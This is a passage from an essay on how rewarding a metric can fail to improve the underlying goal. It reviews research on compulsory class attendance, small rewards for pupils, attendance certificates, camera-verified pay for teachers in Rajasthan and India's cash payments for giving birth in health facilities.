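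That is as large as the gain we would expect if the correlation were entirely causal. With the Dutch spread in attendance, a correlation of .44 would then mean a gain of about 0.15 standard deviations for every 10 points of attendance. The students also did no worse in their other classes, so losses elsewhere don't seem to have offset the gain.

In *Class Attendance and Exam Performance*, Chen and Lin (2008) taught some of the material to only one of two sections of the same course, chosen at random. Students attended or stayed away as usual, so no one had to be kept out or forced to come. For students who chose to attend, lectures improved exam performance by 9.4% to 18%. The method that earlier researchers had used, which estimates an average effect for all students, gave only 5.1%.

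Students who attend voluntarily may be the ones who get the most out of lectures. A reward for attendance mainly changes the behaviour of the other students, so its effect would probably be smaller than the effect of attendance on volunteers.

In a 2001 study, the economist Marburger matched each student's absences to the exam questions on the material taught in the missed classes. Motivation is less likely to distort this comparison, because an unmotivated student should do badly on every topic, not just the ones he missed. Andrietti and Velasco (2015), in *Lecture Attendance, Study Time, and Academic Performance*, count this among the studies that found a benefit from attendance. Kapoor and colleagues list a later paper by Marburger among those in which compulsory attendance was associated with better grades.

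An attendance rule can also raise exam scores without raising attendance much. *What is behind class attendance in college economics courses?* (2014) describes a policy that significantly improved results on an economics final exam, although attendance hardly changed. Students had moved some of their study time from other courses to economics. The policy succeeded as measured by the economics exam, but the university would need to know what happened in the other courses before calling it a success overall.

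### Class time against study time

Andrietti and Velasco measured both attendance and private study in two consecutive econometrics courses at a university in Madrid. They recorded attendance at every lecture and told students that absences would not affect their grades. Students who took both exams attended 31% of the lectures on average.

The researchers first compared students with one another, allowing for earlier grades and other signs of ability. Attendance ten percentage points higher was associated with about one more mark out of 100, and an extra hour of study a week with 1.2 more marks. On these estimates, an hour in a lecture looked about twice as valuable as an hour of private study.

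Andrietti and Velasco then compared each student's results in the first course with their results in the second. This comparison removes the effect of anything that stays constant about a student, such as general ability or motivation. The estimated benefit of 10 points of attendance fell to about a tenth of a mark, while that of an extra hour of study rose to about 2.2 marks. They concluded that better students go to more lectures and would get higher grades anyway.

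The sample is too small to show whether attending lectures helps. Only 66 students took both exams and answered both surveys, and the true effect of a 10-point increase in attendance could be anything from a loss of about two marks to a gain of about two. That range includes the one-mark gain from the first comparison. The estimate for study time is also imprecise, and it relies on students' own reports of how long they studied. Even so, the results are better evidence that private study helps than that attending lectures doesn't help.

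A reform in Greek high schools let good students miss more classes. Until 2006, pupils could miss 114 class periods a year, 64 of them with an excuse from a parent or doctor, and those who missed more had to repeat the year. The government then allowed pupils who had averaged more than 75% the year before to miss another 50 periods with their parents' permission. Goulas, Griselda and Megalokonomou (2023), in *Compulsory class attendance versus autonomy*, followed the first final-year pupils under the new rule. They measured how results changed between the last two years of school, then compared that change between pupils above and below 75%, and between this cohort and the previous one.

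The pupils with extra freedom missed about four more periods than they otherwise would have. Their grades rose by 0.07 standard deviations in subjects that counted for university admission and did not change detectably in other subjects. They also got into more selective degree programmes. Parents could excuse only whole days, so pupils could not skip just the unimportant subjects. At home, though, they could study whatever mattered most to them.

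Four periods is less than one school day, which seems very little time to produce even a small gain. But the average includes pupils who took no extra time off, so others must have taken more than four. Goulas and colleagues add that pupils may have worked harder because the policy treated them as independent learners. The reform suggests that the last few hours of compulsory attendance were worth less to good pupils than time at home. These pupils still attended the great majority of their classes, so the reform doesn't show what the other hours were worth.

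### Timetables at a British university

Some of the most detailed recent evidence comes from a large British university where most attendance was voluntary. *Timetables, Attendance and Academic Achievement in Higher Education* (Delavande, Del Bono and colleagues, 2026) uses card-swipe records covering more than 300,000 occasions on which a first-year student was due in class. Students could not normally choose their small-group classes. The university's computer assigned students to these classes largely at random, so two students on the same course could have very different weekly timetables.

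Overall attendance was 65%, but the timetable affected it. Attendance was about 1.5 percentage points higher at classes immediately before or after another class, and about 0.9 points lower at a student's only class of the day. Early morning classes had the lowest attendance, by at least 5.8 points. Students who skipped a lone class tended to compensate by going to other sessions of the same course, so their attendance over the whole course was, if anything, higher.

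Attending classes had no detectable effect on marks, whether the classes were isolated or consecutive. Higher attendance was still clearly correlated with better marks among the same students, but there was little evidence that changing attendance changed marks.

But most of these changes in attendance were small. Even at the rate Dobkin and colleagues found, an extra 1.5 points of attendance would raise exam scores by less than 0.03 standard deviations, which would be very hard to detect. The larger differences are more informative. Attendance was about five points lower on Fridays than on Mondays, but students with Friday classes did about as well as those with Monday classes. Attendance was higher midweek than on Fridays, but students with midweek classes got lower marks than those with Monday classes. Differences in attendance don't explain this pattern, though tiredness and preparation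 time also vary over the week and could hide a modest benefit from attendance.

Delavande and colleagues also found signs that attendance and marks were more closely linked in courses with laboratory sessions, although the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. A missed experiment is harder to make up at home than a missed lecture.

### Why the results disagree

The researchers who found gains and those who found none mostly studied different situations. Student ability doesn't explain the different results of the two cut-off studies very well, because both estimated the effect for students near the middle. Dobkin and colleagues studied students near the median of their class, and the Dutch cut-off of 7 was almost exactly the average for students who had finished their first year on time. Neither study therefore shows how compulsion affects the weakest students, who may benefit most, judging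 by the old psychology data.

The amount of required attendance differed much more. The American students had to attend one class, from the midterm onwards. The Dutch students had to attend tutorials in all their courses for a year, which took about seven hours a week including travel. Students might take the first hour or two from sleep or television, but they are more likely to take further hours from studying, so the loss grows as more hours are required.

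When only one course requires attendance, students can also make time for it by spending less on their other courses, which they can't do if every course requires it. Delavande and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in the wider literature, where researchers who study a single course, often in economics, tend to find that attendance helps, while those who study a whole university tend not to. They attribute this partly to the subject, since attendance seems to matter more in quantitative courses, and partly to students' freedom to shift effort between courses.

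The effect of attendance must also depend on what happens in class. Chen and Lin tested students on lecture material that only one section received, so students in that section had a particular reason to be there. In a course with good notes online, a student who stays at home may miss very little. If a lecturer says in class what will be on the exam, attendance will raise exam scores even where it adds little to learning. Exam scores are only a proxy for learning, and none of these studies can fully separate the two.

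Kapoor and colleagues also suggest that some of the earlier gains may not have been real, because the students or cohorts being compared may have differed in ways the researchers could not see. This is a reasonable worry about the three studies behind the figure of .21, but it is less convincing against Dobkin and colleagues, who used nearly the same design as the Dutch study.

### Reminders and voluntary commitments

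Universities can also raise attendance without making it compulsory. According to Credé and colleagues, researchers found that stressing the importance of attendance at the start of a semester raised average grades by 9% compared with a similar class, and cut the failure rate from 23% to 7%. The effect seems very large for a talk, and the two classes may have differed in other ways.

Cortinhas (2025) emailed students who had missed a tutorial. According to Glessmer's summary, *Currently reading Cortinhas (2025)*, the emails raised attendance compared with a group that got none, although the effect faded somewhat over time. Higher tutorial attendance was also correlated with higher final grades, but lecture attendance was not. This correlation doesn't show whether the emails improved anyone's grades. Glessmer wonders whether the emails worked partly because students felt that someone had noticed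 their absence and cared.

In *Choosing to learn*, Cullen and Oppenheimer (2024) let students at Carnegie Mellon University decide whether attendance should count toward their grade. They first surveyed 101 students, who said they learned more in classes with compulsory attendance but enjoyed them far less. They then ran an experiment in an introductory philosophy course with 104 students. Four teaching assistants each taught two weekly discussion sections, one of which was randomly assigned compulsory attendance. In that section, students who missed no more than three meetings gained 3% on their final grade, and the rest lost 3%. In the other section, students chose at the start of the semester whether to accept the same terms.

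Ninety per cent accepted. Attendance fell over the semester in the compulsory sections but held steady in the sections with a choice. Average attendance was also higher in the sections with a choice, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

The comparison favours the sections with a choice, because the researchers did not record the attendance of students who opted out. If the least committed students opted out, they were missing from the attendance figures for those sections, while similar students in the compulsory sections were still counted. Cullen and Oppenheimer acknowledge that they cannot say how the students who opted out behaved. They also report no exam results for this experiment, so it tests the effect on the metric, attendance, but not on the goal, learning.

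In *Autonomy Boosts College Student Attendance and Performance*, Kish reports for the university that in five other classes, between 73% and 95% of students chose to make attendance count, and few regretted it. Many students evidently consider their own low attendance a problem and welcome help with it. Students who opt into a penalty for absence early in the term probably intend to listen when they attend later, so offering the choice is a more promising way to raise attendance than imposing the same penalty on everyone. But it is still unknown whether students learn more as a result of making this commitment.

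### How far the classroom example holds

Manheim says only that rewarding attendance may benefit nobody, and the evidence supports that limited claim. Across the Dutch programme, a severe rule raised attendance but left grades roughly unchanged. Grades probably fell in two of its courses, which is worse than he suggests. But compulsory attendance raised exam scores in the three American economics classes, so his example is not a general finding about attendance.

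His account of what goes wrong has less support. He imagines reluctant students sleeping through class or disturbing the others. None of these researchers recorded whether students slept, but the Dutch data offer a check on disturbance. In the two voluntary courses, students just above the cut-off averaged 6.77 while the rule was in force and 6.88 in the year after it ended, a difference that could easily be chance. Any disturbance therefore did little measurable harm to their grades. The rule more likely harmed the reluctant students themselves, who may have been awake and listening but had less time to study in the way that suited them.

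## Paying pupils and teachers to be in school

Rewarding attendance looks more promising with young children from poor families than with university students, who may be studying at home when they skip class. A nine-year-old who misses school probably isn't studying, and if her parents have had little schooling, they can't easily teach her what she missed. Visaria, Dehejia and colleagues (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Rewards for Student Attendance*, tested rewards in the slums of Ahmedabad, a city in western India, where an organisation called Gyan Shala runs free one-room classes. About a quarter of the pupils were absent on a given day. The administrators believed this was often because they wanted to play or because a sibling had the day off.

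### Two pencils and an eraser

The experiment covered 799 pupils from 68 third-grade classes. In December 2011, supervisors told randomly chosen classes that every pupil who attended more than 85% of the next 39 school days would get two pencils and an animal-shaped eraser. They also explained why attendance mattered and put up a chart where the teacher marked who came each day. Teachers in the other classes kept the same chart but did not display it. Investigators measured attendance independently by calling the roll on six unannounced visits during the year.

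Visaria and colleagues classed the 596 pupils who were present at the first visit, in August, as high attenders and the 203 who were absent as low attenders. One visit is a rough test of a child's habits, but in classes without the reward, the high attenders went on to attend 82% of days during the 39-day period and the low attenders 68%.

The table shows the estimated effects of the reward, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error is how far chance typically moves an estimate. Researchers usually don't rule out chance unless an effect is at least about twice its standard error.

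| | High attenders | Low attenders |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance during the scheme | +6.7 points (3.4) | +9.3 points (6.9) |
| Attendance one month after | +1.1 points (3.9) | +2.2 points (7.8) |
| Attendance two months after | +0.2 points (4.5) | −13.9 points (6.8) |
| Later test score (standard deviations) | +0.06 (0.22) | −0.59 (0.24) |

The reward raised attendance while it lasted. Across all pupils, the gain was 7.4 percentage points (standard error 3.4), or about three extra days out of 39. The teachers' charts show a smaller difference of about a day and a half. Neither group's gain is significant at the 5% level by itself.

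Two months after the scheme ended, high attenders came as often as they would have without it, but low attenders seemed to come much less. The estimated fall of 13.9 points is very imprecise, and the true figure could be anything from less than one point to 27. The estimate also depends heavily on attendance before the scheme. At the last visit, 65% of low attenders in the reward classes were present, compared with 69% in the other classes, a much smaller gap. But on two visits in the autumn, low attenders in the reward classes had been ahead by about 11 points, and the estimate includes the loss of that lead as an effect of the reward. Visaria and colleagues had assigned the classes at random, so the lead may have been due to chance and would then have disappeared anyway. In that case, the reward worked better during the scheme than the table suggests and did less harm afterwards.

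An independent company tested the pupils in mathematics and science two to three months after the scheme. High attenders scored about the same whether or not their class was offered the reward, although the estimate is too rough to rule out a moderate gain or loss. Low attenders scored 0.59 standard deviations lower if their class was offered the reward, though the true loss could be anywhere from 0.13 to 1.05.

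A loss of 0.59 is surprisingly large for a scheme that handed out pencils. Visaria and colleagues calculate that low attenders missed about eight extra days after it ended, and eight days can't plausibly explain the loss. These pupils did about as well as others on simple questions and worse on most of the harder ones, so they may have made less effort or given up sooner. Gyan Shala could afford to have only some of the papers marked, and the researchers say they have attendance data for just 308 of the 584 pupils with scores, yet they split 571 of them into high and low attenders. They report similar results for the 308.

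### How a reward can reduce interest

A reward can weaken people's motive to do things they already enjoy or think worthwhile. The reward makes up for the weaker motive while it is on offer, but once it stops, people may have less reason to continue than they had before it began.

*The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards* (Robinson, Gallus and colleagues, 2021) describes a classic 1973 experiment in which the psychologists Lepper, Greene and Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a "Good Player" award for drawing with magic markers. Afterwards, those children chose to spend less time with the markers. Children who received the same award as a surprise did not lose interest. The psychologists proposed that a promised award changes how children see their own behaviour. A child who draws to win an award may conclude that she doesn't draw for pleasure.

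The earlier equations for attendance and grades held motivation fixed and let the reward change only attendance. If a reward lowers motivation, which is a common cause of attendance and learning, both can fall. The two may then remain linked, because the pupils who lose interest come less often and learn less.

Visaria and colleagues looked for a loss of interest by asking pupils to rate how much they liked each subject on a seven-point scale of happy and sad faces. Among low attenders, liking for mathematics rose slightly less in the reward classes than in the others between the scheme and the last visit, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They found a clear difference only among the 60 low attenders who were also absent at the last visit, whose liking for mathematics rose by 0.65 points without the reward and fell by 0.27 points with it. Liking for science showed no such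 effect. The researchers believe the reward influenced who was absent at the last visit. If so, the absent pupils in the reward classes were different kinds of pupils from those in the other classes, and comparing the two groups is unsafe.

The interviewers also asked pupils how well an imaginary child would do on a difficult sum, to gauge the pupils' own optimism. Low attenders in the reward classes gave the child 0.31 fewer stars out of five (standard error 0.14). They were also slightly less likely to think they could learn to solve a crossword, though nearly all still thought they could. The interviews took place during the scheme, when attendance was up, so the answers can't show what happened when the reward ended. They fit better with pupils becoming discouraged while it was still on offer.

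The scheme gave low attenders good reason to be discouraged. Even with the reward, only 45% of them reached the target, and the chart on the wall let everyone see who was falling behind. Visaria and colleagues found no significant fall in later attendance among low attenders who had reached the target. Among those who had missed it, attendance fell by an estimated 16.8 points, although this was not quite significant at the 5% level. A target based on each child's own past attendance might have avoided this, but it would have been harder to run and to explain to nine-year-olds. The experiment can't separate the effect of the pencils from that of the speech and the public chart.

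### Certificates for perfect attendance

American schools often give pupils certificates for good attendance. Robinson and colleagues tested these on 15,329 pupils in grades 6 to 12 in California who had each gone at least one month without an absence in the autumn of 2015. In late January, they sent a third of the pupils a letter offering a certificate for perfect attendance in February. Another third received an unexpected certificate for a month they had already completed. The rest got no letter.

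The researchers expected both kinds of award to improve attendance. In February, pupils without a letter missed an average of 0.72 days each. The offer made no difference to that average, but pupils who got the surprise certificate missed 0.06 days more (standard error 0.025), an increase of about 8%. In March, after the offer had expired, pupils who had received it missed 0.07 days more than those without a letter (standard error 0.028), and the effect of the surprise certificate was no longer statistically significant. The researchers had not planned the March comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the February one.

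The offer seems to have worked on the youngest pupils, since sixth graders missed about 0.12 fewer days in February. This finding also came from searching the data after the main result, but it agrees with earlier research in which symbolic prizes motivated younger children more than older ones.

Loss of interest could explain why attendance fell once the offer expired. It doesn't easily explain why surprise certificates did harm, because nobody who got one had attended in order to win it. Robinson and colleagues suggest that pupils draw conclusions from the existence of an award. If the school gives a certificate for a month without absences, pupils may infer that most of their classmates miss at least a day and that the school doesn't expect otherwise. A pupil who receives the certificate learns that she attends more than most of her classmates and may feel entitled to a day off.

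They found some support for this in the pupils' grades and test scores. The surprise certificate led to 0.13 more days of absence among pupils with weak results, who were probably less used to praise from school, while pupils with strong results hardly reacted. But the researchers had grades and scores for only 42% of the sample, and these dated from the end of the year, after the letters had gone out.

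They also asked 311 young adults to imagine being a tenth grader who had just received one of the letters, or none. Of those who imagined a surprise certificate, 93% thought they had missed less school than their classmates, compared with 65% of those who imagined the offer and 38% of those who imagined no letter. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because those who imagined the certificate knew their attendance had been perfect and the others knew nothing about theirs. Their answers about how strongly the school expected them to attend as they had are more useful. On a seven-point scale, the ratings were 5.8 with no letter, 5.3 with the offer and 4.6 with the certificate. The adults were only guessing how a teenager would think, but their guesses fit the theory.

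In an interview for Quartz's *what actually motivates people at work*, Robinson was reluctant to generalise, but thought there was something wrong with giving people an award for what they are expected to do anyway. Only 2% of the teachers her team surveyed predicted that a surprise award would make pupils attend less. The experiment did not measure the awards' effect on learning, so it shows only that a reward can fail to raise even the rewarded metric.

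### Cash for families

Governments offer much larger rewards through conditional cash transfers, which pay poor families if their children go to school. Mexico's Progresa programme, which began in 1997, required 85% attendance, about the same target as in Ahmedabad. Parents receive the money and can use it to pay for the bus or to manage without a child's wages, so it may remove obstacles that a pencil would not.

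In a 2014 review of 35 studies, Baird, Ferreira, Özler and Woolcock found that conditional transfers raised the odds that a child was enrolled by 41%, which would increase an enrolment rate of 80% to about 85%. Transfers without conditions raised the odds by 23%, and the difference between the two could have been due to chance. The condition seemed to matter more where programmes enforced it, since those that monitored attendance and penalised absence raised the odds by about 60%. Attendance also improved, but the effect on test scores was small at best.

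Getting children into school may be worth paying for even if their scores don't rise at first, and some programmes also aim to relieve poverty or reduce child labour. But paying for attendance can increase learning only as much as the school teaches the children who come, and in many poor countries teachers are often absent. Muralidharan, Das and colleagues (2017), in *The fiscal cost of weak governance*, found 23.6% of teachers absent during unannounced visits to schools in 1,297 Indian villages.

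### Teachers with cameras

In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) tested a reward for teachers' attendance and found that it increased both attendance and learning. They ran the experiment in rural Rajasthan, in north-west India, where the organisation Seva Mandir runs schools with one teacher and about 20 pupils each, for children who might not otherwise attend school. Before the experiment, the teachers were absent 44% of the time, even though Seva Mandir scolded absent teachers and threatened to dismiss them.

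Starting in September 2003, Seva Mandir gave cameras to the teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped the date and time on each picture. A day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children.

Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month, about $23 at the time. Teachers with cameras earned the same for 20 days' work, plus 50 rupees for each extra day and minus 50 for each day below 20. Their pay could not fall below 500 rupees, so a teacher who worked ten days or fewer in a month earned the same as one who never came.

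Over the next two and a half years, teachers with cameras were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% in the other schools. Duflo and colleagues checked this with their own unannounced visits, which had no effect on pay. They found little cheating. Only 4% of 1,337 comparisons had photographs showing a valid day when the visitor had found the teacher absent.

The money affected attendance, though the cameras may also have worked by making teachers feel watched. A teacher who had missed most of the month could not raise her pay by working the last few days, although the camera still recorded her absence. On the first day of the next month, her pay again depended on coming. Such teachers were 19 percentage points more likely to work on the first day of a month than on the last day of the month before. Teachers who were already earning the daily bonus showed no such jump. However, the experiment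 had no group of teachers who had cameras without the new pay.

After about a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those in the comparison schools (standard error 0.09). A test halfway through the year had estimated the same gain more precisely (standard error 0.06). The pupils also did better on a measure other than the researchers' own test. By early 2006, 26% of pupils in the camera schools had moved on to government schools, which required them to show they were ready, compared with 16% in the comparison schools.

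### Why a teacher's presence can carry learning

When a school's only teacher stays away, the school closes and none of her pupils are taught that day. The camera schools provided about 54 more child-days of teaching a month than the others, where a child-day is one child in class for one day. A pupil who comes on an extra day adds at most one child-day, in a lesson that would have taken place anyway.

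Teaching, the intermediate step, also takes little extra effort once a teacher is in school. A pupil who comes for a pencil can easily ignore the lesson, but a teacher facing 20 children has few easier ways to pass the day than to teach them. Duflo and colleagues worried that teachers would make up for coming more often by doing less once there, so visitors who found a school open noted whether the teacher was talking to the children, whether the children were in the classroom and whether there was writing on the blackboard. All three were about as common in the camera schools as in the others. These measures are crude, but they would probably have revealed a teacher who came just for the photograph.

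The teachers' extra days at school also took little time away from other work that helped the pupils. In interviews, teachers said they spent little time preparing lessons and were busy with their households and fields when not at school. By contrast, the Dutch students who had to attend tutorials may have lost time for private study.

Nobody paid the pupils to attend, so those who came on the extra days the school was open had chosen to be there, like the volunteers who gained from lectures in Chen and Lin's experiment. Pupils' attendance on days when the school was open stayed at 46%, but because it opened more often, each child was taught on 37% of days instead of 28%.

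Data from schools without the reward would have given a poor idea of how well it would work. In these comparison schools, Duflo and colleagues estimated that pupils whose school was always open would score only 0.20 standard deviations above pupils whose school never opened, and even that difference could have been due to chance. The experiment implied a difference of about one standard deviation. Both figures extrapolate well beyond the observed range, and the second has a standard error of more than 0.4. Measurement error probably explains the lower estimate, since a common cause would make the metric look more useful than it is. A handful of random visits gives only a rough idea of how often a school opens, and such errors weaken a correlation. When the researchers used daily photographs from the camera schools, they estimated a difference of 0.87 standard deviations.

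The result may not carry over to countries where a substitute takes the class when the teacher is absent. According to *Socioeconomic differences in the long-term effects of teacher absence on student outcomes*, teachers in the United States and Norway are absent only about 5–6% of the time, so there is far less absence to reduce, and schools usually stay open when a teacher is away. Absences can still harm pupils there, because substitutes are often less qualified and don't know the class's routines.

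Attendance also doesn't guarantee teaching in larger schools, where a teacher can be on the premises but not in class. Schipper and Rodriguez-Segura (2022), in *Teacher Incentives and Attendance*, found that only 38% of early-grade teachers in Tanzanian public schools were teaching in a classroom during unannounced visits. Photographing teachers at the school gate would do little to get those already at school to teach. Rewards for pupils' test results did increase teachers' classroom attendance and teaching, even though the scheme paid nothing for attendance.

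A similar idea did less well in Kenya, where Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer evaluated prizes for teachers in schools with high or improving exam results (*Teacher Incentives*). Scores rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, but the teachers were absent as often as before. They held more exam preparation sessions, and once the prizes ended, their pupils did no better than others. Test scores measure learning more directly than attendance does, but the teachers had raised them in a way that added little lasting knowledge.

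### Who keeps the register

Another Kenyan programme did reward teachers for presence, but it failed because it relied on headmasters to record attendance. Banerjee and Duflo describe the experiment in *Addressing Absence*, and Kremer and Chen reported it in 2001. A charity offered preschool teachers a bicycle at the end of term for good attendance. If a teacher fell short, the school kept the money for the bicycle, and the headmaster and school committee could decide how to spend it.

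The headmasters therefore had a reason to be strict, but they all marked their teachers present often enough to win the prize. During unannounced visits, teachers were absent just as often as in schools without the prize. Banerjee and Duflo think the headmasters wanted to avoid a quarrel or felt sorry for the teachers.

The programme rewarded a mark in a register, which a headmaster could make without the teacher coming to school, so this failure had nothing to do with the value of a teacher's presence. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, it is metric manipulation, except that the headmaster altered the metric, rather than the charity that offered the reward or the teacher who received it. Seva Mandir prevented this by using cameras that stamped the date on each photograph, and by calculating teachers' pay itself instead of leaving it to a colleague.

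Accurate attendance records don't reduce absence if nobody acts on them. After the camera experiment, the government of Rajasthan introduced time-stamp machines for its nurses, who were absent about 44% of the time. It announced that it would halve the pay of nurses who missed half their days and dismiss those who kept staying away. Duflo and colleagues report that absence fell by about half in the first few months, while the government enforced these penalties. Then officials began to excuse large numbers of absences. Although the machines still recorded attendance, the nurses were soon absent as often as those outside the scheme.

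## Cash for giving birth in a clinic

Nurse absence is a particular problem when a government pays patients to visit clinics. In April 2005, India launched the Janani Suraksha Yojana, or "safe motherhood scheme", which gives women cash for giving birth in a health facility instead of at home. By 2010–11 it was paying more than 11 million women a year. The scheme is meant to help mothers and newborns survive, and the metric it rewards is where the birth takes place.

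*Financial Incentives in Health* (Powell-Jackson, Mazumdar and Mills, 2015) describes the payments in the early years. In ten states where few women gave birth in facilities, every woman qualified for 1,400 rupees (about $31) in the countryside or 1,000 in a town. The other states paid 700 or 600 rupees and limited eligibility mainly to poor women and women from disadvantaged castes and tribes. Community health workers also earned up to 600 rupees for each woman they brought in. The 1,400 rupees was about 28 days' wages for a casual rural labourer and more than the $25 that families had typically paid for a birth in a public facility.

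There were good reasons to expect the scheme to save lives. Almost 40% of newborn deaths in India happen during labour or in the following 24 hours, according to *Comparison of Janani Suraksha Yojana (JSY) and augmented Arogya Laxmi scheme (ALS)*, and simple medical procedures can prevent most deaths from childbirth. Facility births also seemed to save lives when states were compared. In 2005–06, 99% of births in Kerala took place in facilities and 12 newborns in 1,000 died within a month. In Uttar Pradesh, the figures were 21% and 48.

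But Kerala and Uttar Pradesh differ in many other ways that affect newborns, such as the health of mothers and the position of women. Coffey (2019), in *The association between neonatal death and facility birth in regions of India*, points out that across the country, babies born in facilities before the scheme were hardly more likely to survive than babies born at home. Perhaps the facilities did little good, or perhaps they helped, but many women went to them only once the baby was already in danger.

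The rewarded metric, the share of births in facilities, rose from 38.7% in 2005–06 to 78.9% in 2015–16, 88.6% in 2019–21 and 90.6% in 2023–24, according to the four national surveys compared in Consulate General of India, São Paulo's *NFHS-6 (2023–24)* (2026). Newborn deaths fell from 26 per 1,000 in 2014 to 18 in 2024, and the government gives some of the credit to the scheme, along with several later programmes. But over the same two decades, electricity reached nearly every home and the share of young women who had married before 18 fell from 47% to 20%, so the national trends can't show what the cash achieved.

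### Two evaluations of the same surveys

The first national evaluation, *India's Janani Suraksha Yojana* (Lim, Dandona and colleagues, 2010), had encouraging results. It used large household surveys from 2002–04 and 2007–09. Its main analyses compared women who had received the cash with women who had not, adjusting for recorded differences such as wealth and education. It also compared districts over time to test whether births and deaths changed more where more women had received the cash.

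Powell-Jackson and colleagues used the same surveys and also compared districts over time, but they measured the scheme differently. For each district, they calculated what share of the women who gave birth in a public facility had received the money. This share, which they call coverage, depends mainly on how well officials ran the scheme.

The table shows the estimated effects, with confidence intervals in brackets. The figures from Powell-Jackson and colleagues are the effects of moving from no coverage to full coverage.

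| | Facility births (percentage points) | Newborn deaths per 1,000 live births |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues, matched women | +43.5 (42.5 to 44.6) | −2.3 (−3.7 to −0.9) |
| Lim and colleagues, districts over time | +49.2 (43.2 to 55.1) | −6.2 (−20.4 to 8.1) |
| Powell-Jackson and colleagues, districts over time | +16.0 (13.6 to 19.0) | −3.3 (−8.3 to 1.6) |

The gap in the first column arises largely because women got the cash for giving birth in a facility. Suppose the scheme changes nobody's behaviour. Of 100 women, 40 give birth in facilities, and officials pay 20 of those 40. All 20 recipients had a facility birth, compared with 20 of the other 80 women, or 25%. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the scheme raised facility births by 75 percentage points, even though it had no effect. Lim and colleagues' district comparison has a similar fault, because the share of all mothers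 who receive the cash rises whenever more women go to facilities, for any reason.

Carvalho and Rokicki (2015), in *The impact of India's JSY conditional cash transfer programme*, reran the matching analysis and got nearly the same results. Their replication supports the original calculations, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. The estimate by Powell-Jackson and colleagues is more believable, although they decline to make strong causal claims because well-run districts may have improved in other ways.

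They calculate that the scheme led to 710,000 additional facility births in 2007–08, when it paid about 7.1 million women. That is roughly one extra facility birth for every ten women paid.

The two teams disagree less about newborn deaths than their conclusions suggest. Their central estimates are similar, but Powell-Jackson and colleagues can't rule out that the scheme had no effect. Powell-Jackson and colleagues' central estimate also looks too large. If moving 16% of births to clinics cut deaths by 3.3 per 1,000, each move would have cut the baby's risk by about 21 in 1,000, when the average risk before the scheme was 33 in 1,000. Basic clinics are unlikely to have reduced the risk that much, so the true effect was probably smaller. Neither team could measure the effect on mothers' deaths. Lim and colleagues tried, but the surveys recorded too few.

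### What has to happen after a woman arrives

For a facility birth to save a life, a midwife or doctor must be on duty, know what to do and have the necessary drugs and equipment. Staff must also recognise complications they can't handle and get the woman to a hospital in time. Mother and baby must stay long enough for staff to notice problems after the birth. The scheme paid the woman for giving birth in a facility and the health worker for bringing her there, but it didn't pay for any of these things.

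Clinics were already short of staff when the scheme began. In *Incentivizing Demand for Supply-Constrained Care*, Andrew and Vera-Hernández (2020) report that two years earlier, only 16.5% of districts in the states the scheme concentrated on had met the government's standard for nurses and midwives, and 41% had met the standard for doctors. Facilities received no extra money for the additional births. Each larger public facility went from being responsible for an average of 1.7 births a day to 3.6, including those at the smaller clinics under it.

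Referral mattered more because most of the extra births took place in primary and community health centres rather than district hospitals. Only 18% of community health centres could perform a caesarean section, and most health centres in Uttar Pradesh have to send complicated cases to a district women's hospital (Hirschhorn, Semrau and colleagues, 2015, *Learning before leaping*).

About half of the newborns who die in their first month die within 24 hours of birth. A mother who leaves the clinic after a few hours takes her baby home during the most dangerous day, but the cash did not depend on how long she stayed.

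Andrew and Vera-Hernández tested whether shortages changed the scheme's effect. They studied rural births in nine of the states with the larger payment, using differences in when districts started the scheme. Facility births rose by about 8 percentage points whether a district's larger facilities had many staff and beds or few. In the better-equipped half of districts, the scheme had no detectable effect on perinatal deaths (stillbirths and deaths in the first week). In the worse-equipped half, these deaths rose by 0.9 percentage points (standard error 0.39), from about 3.7% of births.

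If that estimate is right, the reward did harm, probably in part by crowding the wards for women who would have come anyway. The estimate comes from only one split of the data, and a similar split by the capacity of small clinics showed no clear difference. But in the version published under the same title, Andrew and Vera-Hernandez (2024) also found that the scheme was especially harmful in complicated births and that postnatal care got worse, both of which overcrowding would produce.

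They also found that the share of children who were up to date with their vaccinations fell by about two percentage points, perhaps because busy staff moved effort away from vaccination, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. Carvalho, Thacker and colleagues (2014), in *More Evidence on the Impact of India's Conditional Cash Transfer Program*, had found the opposite, that the scheme raised immunisation. Their method works only if women who look alike in the survey are also alike in ways it did not record, such as their interest in health care. The later study avoids that problem, but 70% of its vaccination data came from mothers' memories.

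Poor care does not fully explain the lack of benefit. In an earlier draft of the 2015 evaluation, Mazumdar, Mills and Powell-Jackson (2012) reported no improvement in newborn deaths even in districts where care was relatively good. The better-equipped districts in the 2015 evaluation did not benefit either. But even the relatively good care may have been well short of what a baby in trouble needs.

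### Coaching the staff

If the weak point is what staff do during a birth, one remedy is to work on that directly. The BetterBirth trial in Uttar Pradesh did this with coaching instead of money. In *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017) explain how the programme was supposed to work. Coaching would get birth attendants to follow the World Health Organization's checklist of 28 practices, and following it would save lives.

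The researchers paired 120 public facilities and randomly chose one from each pair for coaching. Nurses visited the chosen facilities about 42 times over eight months, twice a week at first and then less often. They watched births, gave feedback and helped staff solve problems such as missing supplies. Independent observers recorded whether staff carried out 18 of the practices in 15 of the pairs. The researchers followed up 157,145 mothers and their babies across the whole trial.

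| | Coached facilities | Other facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Practices carried out after 2 months | 73% | 42% |
| Practices carried out after 12 months | 62% | 44% |
| Births followed by a death or serious harm to the mother | 15.1% | 15.3% |

The first step in the theory worked, though some of the gain disappeared in the four months after coaching ended. The second step did not work. Most of the outcomes in the last row are serious complications that mothers reported, and these might hide a small change in deaths. But the researchers found no significant difference in deaths alone.

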